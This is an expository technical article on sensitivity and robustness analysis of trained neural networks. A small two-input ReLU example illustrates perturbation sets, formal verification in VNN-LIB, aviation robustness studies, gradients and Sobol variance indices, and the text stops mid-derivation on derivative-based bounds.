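# Sensitivity and robustness analysis of trained neural networks under input and parameter variation

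## What is analysed, and the example network

Sensitivity and robustness analysis of a trained neural network is the study of how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs and parameters, and whether the outputs stay acceptable under those changes. Engineers need it when a network is part of a safety-related system, such as aircraft collision avoidance or nuclear reactor monitoring. The inputs in such systems vary because sensor readings contain noise, bias and drift. The parameters on the device also differ slightly from their trained values because of rounding, hardware faults and manufacturing variation.

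Much of the current work goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an image classifier misclassify a picture by adding a change that a person can hardly see. They searched for the change that maximised the network's error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Since 2020 an annual competition has compared programs that try to prove properties of networks. Its organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that ordinary performance has risen a great deal while formal guarantees are still largely missing.

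### A trained network as a function

Once training has ended, a feedforward network is a fixed function y = f(x; θ). Here x is the vector of inputs and θ the vector of parameters, and the same x and θ give the same y every time. The computation runs through layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i takes the numbers z from the layer before it, multiplies them by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b and applies an activation function σ:

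z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

The weights and biases make up θ. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A network of this kind divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides and computes an affine function, one with constant slopes, on each region (*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, 2026). The slopes can jump from one region to the next, and the overall function may be very complicated.

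Treating a trained network as a fixed function is a slight idealisation. Networks run in finite-precision arithmetic, but verification programs often treat them as real-valued. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the known sources of unsound results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. The order of additions also affects rounding, so parallel hardware that changes the order can return slightly different outputs for the same input. Hand calculation with small round numbers avoids these rounding effects.

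### The example network

Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to compare the methods, and few enough to check on paper. The inputs x1 and x2 are two normalised sensor readings, each between 0 and 2. That square is the operating domain, the range of inputs in which the system is meant to work. The example network computes

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

The example network has six weights (1, 1, 1 and −1 in the hidden layer, 1 and −1 at the output) and three biases, all zero. The output y must stay above 0. The nominal (undisturbed) reading is (1, 0.5), which gives h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5, so y = 1.

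On the operating domain the formula shrinks. Neither reading is negative, so the first ReLU never cuts anything off and h1 = x1 + x2. For the second neuron there is an identity that Liu and colleagues use to build a maximum out of ReLUs: max(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − x2) + x2. It follows that h2 = max(x1, x2) − x2, and therefore

y = x1 + x2 − max(x1, x2) + x2 = x2 + min(x1, x2)

The last step works because the larger of two numbers plus the smaller equals their sum. The domain splits into two regions along the diagonal x1 = x2. Where x1 is at least x2, y = 2·x2, so the first reading has no influence. Where x1 is smaller, y = x1 + x2.

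| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row violates the requirement. Within the domain, a reading violates it exactly when x2 = 0. The short formula also holds slightly outside the domain, as long as x1 + x2 is not negative.

### What test accuracy leaves open

Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a network gets right, so it covers only individual points. Liu and colleagues make the basic objection that the input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can check all of it. Testing at one point gives the network's slopes in that region but little information about the regions between it and the next test point.

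The example network shows the gap. If a tester draws a million readings at random from the operating domain, they all pass with probability one, because the violating edge has no area. But if the second sensor then fails and reports zero, the network violates the requirement immediately.

High accuracy does not prove robustness, and an experiment by Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, suggests that accuracy does not reliably rank networks by robustness either. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and varied only the random seed. The accuracies averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network and each of 100 test images, Le and Cao then used a leading verification program to try to prove that changing every pixel value by up to 0.007 could not alter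 the network's answer. The program succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten networks and a gap of 83 points between the best and the worst.

These figures count the proofs the program found with a limit of five minutes for each. An image without a proof may be vulnerable, or the program may have run out of time. The sample is also small, with ten networks of one small architecture. But the accuracies are so close together that it is hard to see how anyone could have used them to pick out the provable networks.

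### Four questions

Asking whether a network is robust can mean asking any of four questions, and the same network can do well on one and poorly on another.

Sensitivity is the amount by which an output changes for a given change in an input or parameter. At the nominal reading of the example network, raising x2 by 0.1 lifts y from 1 to 1.2, while raising x1 by 0.1 leaves y unchanged. Usage varies. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on assurance for safety-critical networks, Grese and Pasareanu measure sensitivity by the smallest change in a single input that alters the prediction, so a smaller number means a more sensitive input. By their measure x2 scores 0.5, and x1 has no score because no value of x1 in the operating domain brings y down to 0 while x2 stays at 0.5.

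Worst-case robustness is stricter, because the output must stay acceptable for every allowed disturbance. The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs or parameters that an analysis must cover. If each sensor may err by up to 0.3, this set contains all readings within that error. The second reading cannot fall below 0.2, so y cannot fall below 0.4, and the requirement holds throughout the set. If errors may reach 0.5, the set also contains the reading (1, 0), which gives y = 0. This reading is a counterexample, a specific input in the perturbation set that violates the requirement.

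The margin is the distance between the nominal output and the value at which the requirement fails. In the example, the margin is 1. The robustness radius is the largest size below which every perturbation of a given input still meets the requirement. Here it is 0.5, and an error of exactly 0.5 in the second reading is just enough to violate the requirement. The margin is in units of output and the radius in units of input, so even a large margin gives little information about the radius unless one also knows how steeply the output can fall as the input changes.

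Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates such worst-case questions from the statistical question of how often the network fails when disturbances follow a stated distribution. This frequency is the failure probability. Suppose each sensor of the example network can err by up to 0.6, with every error in that range equally likely. The worst case violates the requirement, but violations occur only when the second reading drops by 0.5 or more, which happens one time in twelve. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.125, a drop of 0.5 is four standard deviations, and the failure probability is about 3 in 100,000. Zhao considers the statistical view more practical when nobody is attacking the system, because the risk only has to stay below an acceptable threshold. That seems right, but the estimate is reliable only if the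 distribution matches the real errors, and neither distribution here describes a sensor that sticks at zero.

One can also analyse whether the whole system stays safe. Zhao insists that safety is a property of systems and that it is misleading to speak of the safety of a network alone, because redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight lie outside it. For example, a second, independent alarm might make a brief dip of y below 0 harmless. Conversely, a system can be unsafe even if each output seems acceptable on its own, because the network's outputs affect its later inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines networks that replace the decision tables of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It follows the aircraft and the network together over successive steps of an encounter, an analysis that checks of single outputs could not have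 replaced.

### Local and global claims

The worst-case results for the example network all concern readings near (1, 0.5). They are statements of local robustness, meaning that the output stays acceptable for every point of a perturbation set around one given input. A global claim covers the whole operating domain. For example, "y is above 0 everywhere" is a global claim, but it fails on the edge where x2 = 0. A true global claim is that if two pairs of readings differ by at most 0.1 in each sensor, their outputs differ by at most 0.2. This holds because x2 and min(x1, x2) can each change by at most 0.1.

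This second global claim compares two runs of the same network, so proving it for larger networks takes a lot of computation. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report that local tools can handle thousands of neurons, while the earlier method for the global property they study handled at most 15 ReLU neurons and their own handles up to 500.

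Any classifier with more than one answer has boundaries, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of a boundary get different labels, so no such classifier can meet a requirement that close inputs always agree. The usual fix is to consider the network's confidence. One version requires that no small change to an input turn a confident answer into a different one. Athavale and colleagues found this too strict even for networks that seem intuitively secure, and they propose that two nearby inputs must get the same answer only when the network is confident in both. An uncertain answer could then go to a person for review.

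Most published robustness figures are collections of local claims. Designers want to know how robust a network is in every relevant neighbourhood, but no formal description of those neighbourhoods exists, so in practice they analyse the ones around test inputs, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Whether the results carry over to other inputs has to be tested. Le and Cao split their 100 inputs into two halves and compared the number of proofs each network got on each half. The correlation was never below 96.6% for the digits, but it fell as low as 31.1% for a second task, detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, so a network that looked good on one half could easily look ordinary on the other.

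### Sound and complete methods

Anyone told that a property is "proven" needs to know what kind of method was used. A method is sound if every property it reports as proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

A method can be sound without being complete. Athavale and colleagues work through a small network with the same two hidden neurons as the example network, except that it adds h1 and h2 instead of subtracting. For inputs between 0 and 1, a standard technique that passes whole sets of values through the layers bounds the output between 0 and 3. Calculating by hand shows that the output is x1 + max(x1, x2), which never exceeds 2. The upper bound of 3 is therefore correct but loose. It proves that the output stays below 4, but can't prove that it stays below 2.5, which is also true.

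Papers define "complete" differently. The definition above agrees with the one in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). Szász and colleagues call a method complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. They note that a plain search for bad inputs that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense. Such a search is not sound, so its "true" proves nothing. An assessor cannot do without soundness, and the scoring of the annual competition reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an undecided one earns nothing and a wrong one loses 150.

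### The order of work

The analyst first states the requirement, which specifies the disturbances to consider and the acceptable outputs. The next step is to screen the sensitivities, which takes little computation and shows which inputs are worth analysing further. The analyst then tries to bound the output or prove the requirement and, where proof fails, estimates the failure probability by sampling. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers failure search and probability estimation before formal analysis. That order also makes sense, because a quick search that finds a counterexample avoids a long attempt at proof.

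So far the parameters θ have been fixed. The analyst now varies them too, then closes the loop by adding the physical system the network acts on, and finally assembles the results into an argument that someone else can check.

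## Writing the robustness requirement

A robustness requirement specifies the disturbances that the network must withstand and the outputs that count as acceptable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, requires analysts to describe the domain through clearly defined attributes and to state the input and output values that any stability claim covers. "Rotated by at most 5 degrees" is precise enough for this purpose, but "normal lighting" is too vague.

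### From the data sheet to a perturbation set

Sensor errors differ in how they behave over time, so each kind needs its own numbers. In the table, x is the true value and x′ the reading that reaches the network.

| Disturbance | Reading x′ | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | x + n, with a new n at every reading | standard deviation of n |
| Constant bias | x + b, with one b per device | largest b |
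| Drift | x + r·t | largest rate r, time t since calibration |
| Dropout | 0, or the last value received | the substituted value, longest gap |
| Saturation | x, cut off at the ends of the range | the range |
| Correlated error | x1 + s and x2 + s, with the same s | largest s, common cause |

Suppose the data sheet for both sensors of the example network gives a bias of up to 0.06, a drift of up to 0.01 a month and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The operator recalibrates the sensors once a year, so drift can reach 0.12. If the analyst cuts the noise off at four standard deviations, it adds up to another 0.12. The three limits add up to 0.3, which is the error size in the requirement below.

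Taking the square root of the summed squares would give only 0.18. That method suits independent random errors, but a sensor that has drifted by 0.12 is off by 0.12 at every reading until someone recalibrates it.

The analyst also has to choose the cut-off, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. It exceeds four standard deviations about 6 times in 100,000 readings, or about once every 26 minutes for a sensor read ten times a second. The analyst therefore has to account for noise beyond the cut-off with an estimate of the failure probability.

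The same data sheet gives a distribution for that estimate. A simulation should draw the bias once per device, set the drift by the device's age, and draw new noise for every reading. If it redraws all three for every reading, long runs of bad readings will look much rarer than they are.

Sensor dropout needs a separate perturbation set because the reading jumps to a fixed value, however accurate the sensor was. At the nominal reading (1, 0.5), losing the first sensor gives (0, 0.5) and y = 0.5, which is acceptable, but losing the second violates the requirement. Engineers then have to detect the dropout outside the network, and the requirement has to state that assumption. Saturation is harder to notice because a true value of 3 is read as 2, which is inside the operating domain, so a range check does not reveal the error.

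### Boxes, balls and correlated errors

The most common perturbation set is the box, or L-infinity ball, which limits the change in each input separately:

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every input i

Different sensors can have different limits ε_i. The L2 ball limits the combined change instead:

Σ (x′_i − x_i)² ≤ ε²

For the same ε, the ball lies inside the box. The corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as its faces, where n is the number of inputs. This factor is about 1.4 for two sensors and 32 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A value such as "ε = 0.1" therefore means little unless the analyst also names the norm.

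At the nominal reading only the second sensor matters, so the box and the ball give the same worst case. The reading (0.5, 1), with y = 1.5, separates them:

| Perturbation set around (0.5, 1) | Lowest y | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Box, ε = 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.2, 0.7) |
| L2 ball, ε = 0.3 | 1.08 | (0.29, 0.79) |
| Same error in both sensors, up to 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Opposite errors, up to 0.3 | 1.4 | (0.8, 0.7) |
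| First sensor drops to 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Second sensor drops to 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |

If a common cause always pushes the two sensors in opposite directions, the box overstates the possible fall in y by a factor of six (0.6 instead of 0.1). This overestimate is safe but can make a sound design look inadequate. If the box is small and the correlated change is large, the box understates the effect instead. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) makes this point about filters and other systematic transformations, which change many inputs together in ways that independent limits on each input do not capture.

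### Disturbances of a camera image

A camera image has thousands of inputs, but many of its disturbances depend on only one or two numbers. For pixel values x_i between 0 and 1:

- Brightness: x′_i = x_i + b, with |b| ≤ β
- Contrast: x′_i = μ + c·(x_i − μ), with |c − 1| ≤ γ and μ a fixed mean pixel value
- Blur: x′ = (1 − z)·x + z·(K ∗ x), with 0 ≤ z ≤ 1

In the blur formula, the kernel K is a small grid of weights, and K ∗ x replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. For a slight horizontal motion blur, the kernel averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours.

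Camera motion shifts the image across the pixel grid. To find a pixel's new value, one traces the pixel back to its place in the original image and interpolates between the pixels there. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derive this mapping for flat objects such as road signs and runways. In their example, the camera turns by up to 10 degrees, and one pixel on a stop sign goes from black to white to grey. Because the pixel's value follows a curve as the camera turns, they enclose it between straight-line bounds that a verification program can process.

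Fog or snow has no such formula. Here the set can come from a generative model G, a second network trained to produce realistic images:

S = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r }

The short vector z controls the appearance, and r limits how far z may vary. A proof over S covers only what G can produce, so if G was not trained on examples of wet snow on the lens, the proof does not cover that condition. The analyst therefore needs evidence about G as well as about the network under test.

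### Acceptable outputs

The usual requirement for a classifier is that the class stays the same. A regression network outputs a quantity, so the requirement is usually a bound on the deviation, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ η. The analyst can also measure the deviation from the true value, which reveals a large constant error that a comparison with the network's own undisturbed output cannot detect.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, use the true value as their reference. They study an Airbus landing system in which a network finds the runway corners in a camera image and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. They require the computed position to stay within 1,000 m of the true one. With the standard solver, the median error over 1,000 undisturbed images was already about 201 m. The 1,000 m limit is suitable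 for finding gross failures, but an aircraft close to touchdown would need a much tighter one.

A safety rule relates the inputs of a network f directly to its outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) must hold. Requiring that the predicted class stay the same, or that the output change by no more than a set amount, is a special case. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) adds requirements that a learned model of a physical system conserve energy, or that misread digits cause only a small error in their sum. The digit requirement sets the tolerance by the error's effect on the downstream result, which is often what a safety engineer cares about.

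### The example requirement in VNN-LIB 2.0

The full requirement for the example network is that the output satisfies y > 0 for every reading with 0.7 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.3 and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.8.

VNN-LIB is the common language in which users pass such requirements to verification programs. In version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues define, a query consists of a version line, a declaration of the network's inputs and outputs, and a list of assertions. Without the version line, the example looks like this:

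```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.3))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.8))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The last line negates the requirement because the program searches for an input that makes all the assertions true, and such an input is a counterexample. If none exists, as here, the query is "unsatisfiable" and the requirement holds. With errors of up to 0.5, the query becomes satisfiable. If a user forgets the negation and asserts y > 0, the nominal reading alone is enough to return "satisfiable", which proves nothing about the rest of the box. For a classifier, the negated requirement is that some other class wins.

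The word "real" gives the program explicit permission to ignore the device's rounding. A type such as float32 demands the device's own arithmetic instead.

Version 2.0 also lets a specification declare the same network twice, which the earlier version did not, so the global claim about pairs of nearby readings can be stated. A related declaration covers two networks with the same structure but different weights. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 verification competition had a version 2.0 specification, though some programs used the old format for constructs they did not recognise.

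### The runway-object classifier and later aviation studies

An early industrial application shows how much the choice of set affects the findings. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) examined an Airbus prototype that sorts 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The images came from videos recorded on taxiing aircraft. The network had about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Elboher and colleagues stress that the prototype was never meant for real use.

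They tested local robustness around each of the 1,145 correctly classified images. They modeled noise as a box with ε up to 0.2 and combined it with brightness shifts of up to 0.5. To test contrast changes, they let γ range from 0.1 to 0.9 around a mean pixel value of 0.2585. To express brightness as a standard query, they put an extra layer in front of the network that takes b as an additional input and adds it to every pixel. For contrast changes, c is the only input and the weights encode the image. Noise and contrast could not vary together in this scheme, because that would require multiplying two unknowns, which is not a linear operation.

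If a network is proven robust to a large disturbance, it is also robust to every smaller one, and a counterexample found at a small disturbance rules out robustness to anything larger. One group of researchers used this to infer 59% of their noise and brightness results and 62% of their contrast results without running the verification program. They still ran it 13,231 times for noise and brightness and 3,915 times for contrast. Each query could take up to 22,500 seconds, and 48 of the 1,145 images exceeded the overall limit of 80 hours in the noise and brightness analysis.

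Elboher and colleagues found the classifier considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. They call this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce camera noise but cannot control the weather. At equal parameter sizes, though, the ranking follows from the definitions. A brightness shift of up to 0.1 moves every pixel by the same amount, so the noise box with ε = 0.1 contains every such image. The contrast set with γ = 0.1 also lies inside that box, because no pixel is more than 0.7415 from the mean and so none moves more than about 0.074. Robustness to noise therefore cannot exceed robustness to brightness or contrast changes at the same setting. A fair comparison would need the ranges of noise, brightness and contrast that the camera encounters on a taxiway.

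Newer aviation studies have moved in that direction. Theau and Ducoffe derive their range of camera roll from flight conditions: up to 5 degrees for ordinary crosswind and light turbulence, 10 to 15 for heavy turbulence, and 20 to 30 for extreme cases, since airliners rarely bank more steeply. They also vary contrast. Gradient search found worse failures less often than random sampling did, while a method that repeatedly divides the range of disturbances ruled out more than 80% of it within ten iterations. This method is a search, and it is guaranteed to converge only if the detector keeps selecting the same runway candidate. Durand and colleagues, from the air-taxi company Joby Aviation and the verification firm Safe Intelligence, aim to prove robustness to camera motion formally, and they report practical weaknesses in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible.

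### Two disturbances at once

A vibrating camera produces blur and sensor noise in the same image. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen et al., CVPR 2026) combines the two in one extra layer, whose inputs are the blur kernel's weights and a separate noise value for each pixel.

The experiments comprised 14,340 queries on five image classifiers. Noise alone, up to 0.04 per pixel, led to counterexamples in 0 to 20% of the queries, depending on the network. Adding blur raised the share to between 65 and 99% for four networks and to 24% for the fifth, which had been trained for robustness. In one comparison with horizontal motion blur, the verification program proved 169 of 300 queries for a conventional blur set but only 50 for the combined set.

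Some of this gap comes from a looser definition of blur. The conventional set mixes the original image with one fixed kernel. Duong and colleagues let each kernel weight vary independently, so that a single query can cover all blur directions between 0 and 45 degrees. The weights of a real blur kernel sum to 1, which keeps the overall brightness constant. In that example, 11 weights each range from 0 to 1/5 and their sum is unconstrained. It can exceed 2, so the set also contains images that are far too bright. When comparing networks, they counted only counterexamples that scored as visually similar to the original, which removes some of the extreme cases. The results do show that proving robustness to blur and noise separately gives little assurance about the two together, but the percentages are not failure rates for real cameras.

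### The dispute over norm balls

Critics object that small norm balls do not resemble the errors real systems encounter. Durand and colleagues argue that a ball wide enough to contain the view from a moved camera also contains a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce, so the bounds become too loose to prove anything. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) raises a second objection, that even proving robustness around every training image can leave new images uncovered. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) adds that the neighbourhoods around training images may contain no test data.

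One answer is to use sets with a physical meaning, such as roll angle or contrast. They are smaller and easier to justify to an assessor, but someone has to know in advance which disturbances matter. Learned sets require less of this knowledge. Besides generative models, the two papers on neural specifications propose activation patterns, which group inputs by which neurons they activate. In the example network, the pattern "second neuron inactive" covers every reading with x1 ≤ x2. For these readings, y = x1 + x2, so one short calculation proves the requirement for half the operating domain, except at the corner (0, 0). But the network itself defines these sets, so a pattern may not match a real operating condition.

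The ball can also be defended as a minimum check. Every sensor has some independent noise, so a network that fails within the noise its sensor produces is defective, even if it withstands other disturbances. This holds only if ε is set from the sensor's noise. When the input is a few physical readings, the box is a reasonable model anyway, because its sides can be set from the data sheet. The objection to the ball is much stronger for cameras, where common disturbances change thousands of pixels together.

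### When the set is wrong

If the set is too small, the system can still fail even though the proof is correct. For the readings (1, 0.25) in the example network, the square-root shortcut gives a limit of 0.18, so the second reading cannot fall below 0.07, y stays at or above 0.14, and the requirement holds. With the full limit of 0.3, the second reading can reach 0 and the requirement fails. A verification program given the smaller limit would report that the requirement holds, without any warning, and engineers might notice the mistake only after months of drift.

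A set can also contain inputs whose correct answer differs from the original one. At γ = 0.9, the largest contrast change in the runway study, an image can lose nine tenths of its contrast. A person in dark clothing might then be invisible to a human viewer too, and "no object" would be a fair answer. Such a counterexample isn't evidence of a defect, and retraining the network to remove it could make the network insensitive to real differences. ISO/IEC therefore recommends stability checks for domains in which the expected answer is known to stay similar.

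With sensors, this mistake arises when the analyst counts real change as measurement error. Suppose the output may fall by at most 0.5 from its value at (1, 0.5), and the analyst allows a change of 0.3 in the second reading. The lowest output is 0.4, a fall of 0.6, so the requirement fails. But if 0.2 of that change is a real fall in the measured quantity, the correct output also falls, from 1 to 0.6. The remaining 0.1 is sensor error, which changes the output by only 0.2. The analyst can avoid the false alarm by comparing the output for each disturbed reading with the output for the true reading. This comparison requires the two-copy query form in VNN-LIB 2.0.

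## Measuring which inputs matter

Few projects can examine every sensor equally closely, so a sensitivity ranking helps the analyst decide which inputs justify a better sensor or a long verification run. Computing the ranking can take anywhere from a single derivative calculation to millions of network runs, depending on the method.

### Derivatives at one reading

The Jacobian is the table of a network's partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Automatic differentiation computes it by applying the chain rule to every operation in the network, so the result is exact apart from rounding. In reverse mode, a program runs the network, records which ReLUs were active, and then works backwards from one output, multiplying by the weights of the active neurons. One backward pass gives that output's derivatives with respect to all inputs and takes a few times as long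 as an ordinary run, even with thousands of inputs.

At the nominal reading (1, 0.5), both hidden neurons of the example network are active:

- ∂y/∂x1 = 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0
- ∂y/∂x2 = 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2

Raw derivatives can have different units, so the analyst should multiply each one by its sensor's tolerance before comparing them. Suppose a network's output changes by 0.5 per kelvin and by 0.001 per pascal. If the temperature sensor is accurate to 0.2 K and the pressure sensor to 500 Pa, the products are 0.1 and 0.5, so the pressure reading matters five times as much. In the example network, both tolerances are 0.3, which gives 0 for x1 and 0.6 for x2.

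The same derivatives turn input noise into output noise. If the errors are independent and σ_i is the standard deviation of the error in input i, then to first order

Var(y) ≈ Σ (∂y/∂x_i)² σ_i²

With the data sheet's noise of 0.03 on each sensor, y has a standard deviation of 0.06 at (1, 0.5). At (0.5, 1), both derivatives are 1 and the standard deviation is 0.042. If the errors are correlated, the variance of y gains a term 2·(∂y/∂x_i)(∂y/∂x_j)·Cov(x_i, x_j) for each pair of inputs. The standard deviation at (0.5, 1) rises to 0.06 if both sensors always err by the same amount in the same direction, and falls to 0 if they always err by equal amounts in opposite directions.

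All of this assumes that the slopes stay constant over the range of the errors. A large enough change in x1 can affect y even though the gradient (0, 2) has a zero slope for x1. If x1 falls to 0.2, the reading crosses the diagonal x1 = x2 and y drops to 0.7, while a linear prediction from the gradient still gives 1.0. On the diagonal, at (0.5, 0.5), the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.042, depending on which side's slopes the software uses. The true standard deviation is 0.049, and the noise also lowers the average output by 0.017, which the formula omits.

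We can quickly check for this problem by comparing a neuron's input with how much the sensor errors can change it. At (1, 0.5) the second neuron receives x1 − x2 = 0.5, and errors of 0.3 in each sensor can change that by up to 0.6. The neuron can therefore switch off inside the perturbation set, so the gradient does not hold for the whole set.

### Changing one input at a time

The next step is to sweep one input through its whole range while holding the others at their nominal values. With x2 fixed at 0.5, y rises from 0.5 to 1 and then stays flat as x1 increases from 0 to 2. With x1 fixed at 1, y rises from 0 to 3 as x2 increases over its range. Each sweep uses 21 points, for 42 runs in total. The plots show an influence of x1 that did not appear in the gradient.

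Sweeps miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Starting from the nominal reading (1, 0.5), lowering x1 to 0.4 reduces y by 0.1, and raising x2 to 1 increases it by 1. Adding these changes gives a prediction of y = 1.9, but the network returns 1.4 when both inputs change. The same sweep of x1 moves y by 2 at x2 = 2, compared with 0.5 at the nominal x2. In the worst case, sweeps detect no effect from either input. For example, the function (x1 − 1)(x2 − 0.5) is zero along both sweep lines through the nominal reading but reaches 1.5 at (2, 2).

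Sweeping one input at a time explores a smaller share of the operating domain as the number of inputs grows. If the domain is a box with equal sides and the nominal reading is at its centre, every point of every sweep lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box. That ball fills 79% of the box with two inputs and 0.25% with ten.

The Morris method, a common screening technique, reduces the problem by changing one input at a time by a small step, starting from many random points. In the example network, the slope for x1 is 0 on one half of the domain and 1 on the other, so it averages 0.5. The slope for x2 averages 1.5. A wide spread among an input's slopes means that the network is nonlinear in that input or that the input interacts with others, but the analyst can't tell which from the spread alone.

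### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. The analyst first gives every input a probability distribution. If the inputs are independent, the output splits into a constant, one part for each input alone and one part for the pair:

y = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Here f0 is the mean of y. The part f1 is the mean of y for a given x1, minus f0, and f2 is the same for x2. Whatever remains is the interaction f12. Each part averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, so the product of two different parts also averages to zero, and the variances simply add up:

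Var(y) = V1 + V2 + V12

The first-order index of x1 is V1/Var(y). *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes this as the expected reduction in variance from fixing x1. The total index is (V1 + V12)/Var(y), which adds every interaction that involves x1. It equals the share of the variance that remains, on average, when everything except x1 is fixed.

For the example network, let both inputs be uniform on [0, 2]. Averaging y = x2 + min(x1, x2) over one input at a time gives

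- mean of y for a given x1: 1 + x1 − x1²/4, with variance V1 = 4/45
- mean of y for a given x2: 2·x2 − x2²/4, with variance V2 = 34/45

The full variance is 40/45, which leaves V12 = 2/45 for the interaction. The first-order indices are therefore 0.10 for x1 and 0.85 for x2, and the total indices are 0.15 and 0.90. The total indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

For larger networks, the indices must be estimated by sampling. The analyst draws two independent sets of n readings, A and B, and for each input i makes a hybrid set by copying A and replacing only input i with its values from B. Half the mean squared difference between the outputs for A and the hybrid set estimates the variance used in the total index of i. For example, suppose one reading in A is (1, 0.5) and its counterpart in B is (0.2, 1.4). Replacing x1 gives (0.2, 0.5) and changes the output from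 1 to 0.7, so half the squared change is 0.045. Replacing x2 gives (1, 1.4) and changes the output from 1 to 2.4, so half the squared change is 0.98. Over many pairs, the averages approach 6/45 and 36/45. For the first-order index, the analyst compares the hybrid set with B instead, because these two share only input i, and subtracts half the mean squared difference from the full variance.

*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) puts the number of model runs at 2n for one index, (p + 1)n for the first-order indices of all p inputs, and 2^p·n for every possible combination of inputs. For a 32 by 32 pixel image and n = 1,000, all first-order indices take about a million runs. This is feasible for a small network, but nobody can compute all the interactions. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes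 a hundred times as many runs.

Some analysts replace the model with a faster approximation. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol indices when there are enough runs to build an accurate approximation, and its demonstration uses 1,000 runs. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) fits a polynomial and computes the indices directly from its coefficients. A trained network is usually fast enough without an approximation, so this approach is mostly useful when every run also involves a slow physical simulation.

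An analyst who has only recorded data and cannot choose the inputs can still estimate an input's first-order index by sorting the records by that input, cutting them into groups and computing the variance of the group averages. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) develops this approach for analog networks with up to about 200,000 uncertain parameters and adds a test for indices that are indistinguishable from zero. The method does not yet cover interactions, which its authors expect to be important in such networks.

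Every Sobol index depends on the distributions chosen for the inputs. The total index of x1 is 0.15 when the inputs range over the whole domain, which covers all the readings the system may encounter. It drops below 0.001 when the inputs vary uniformly within 0.3 of the nominal reading (1, 0.5), which represents sensor error around that point.

### A cheaper bound from derivatives

Derivative-based global measures average the squared slope over the whole domain:

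ν_i = mean of (∂y/∂x_i)²

One backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs at once, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of inputs. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, explain how ν_i limits the total index. A Poincaré inequality states that the variance of a function of one variable is at most a constant C times its mean squared slope. Applying it to the part of the network's output that involves x_i, with all the other inputs held fixed, and then averaging over those other inputs gives

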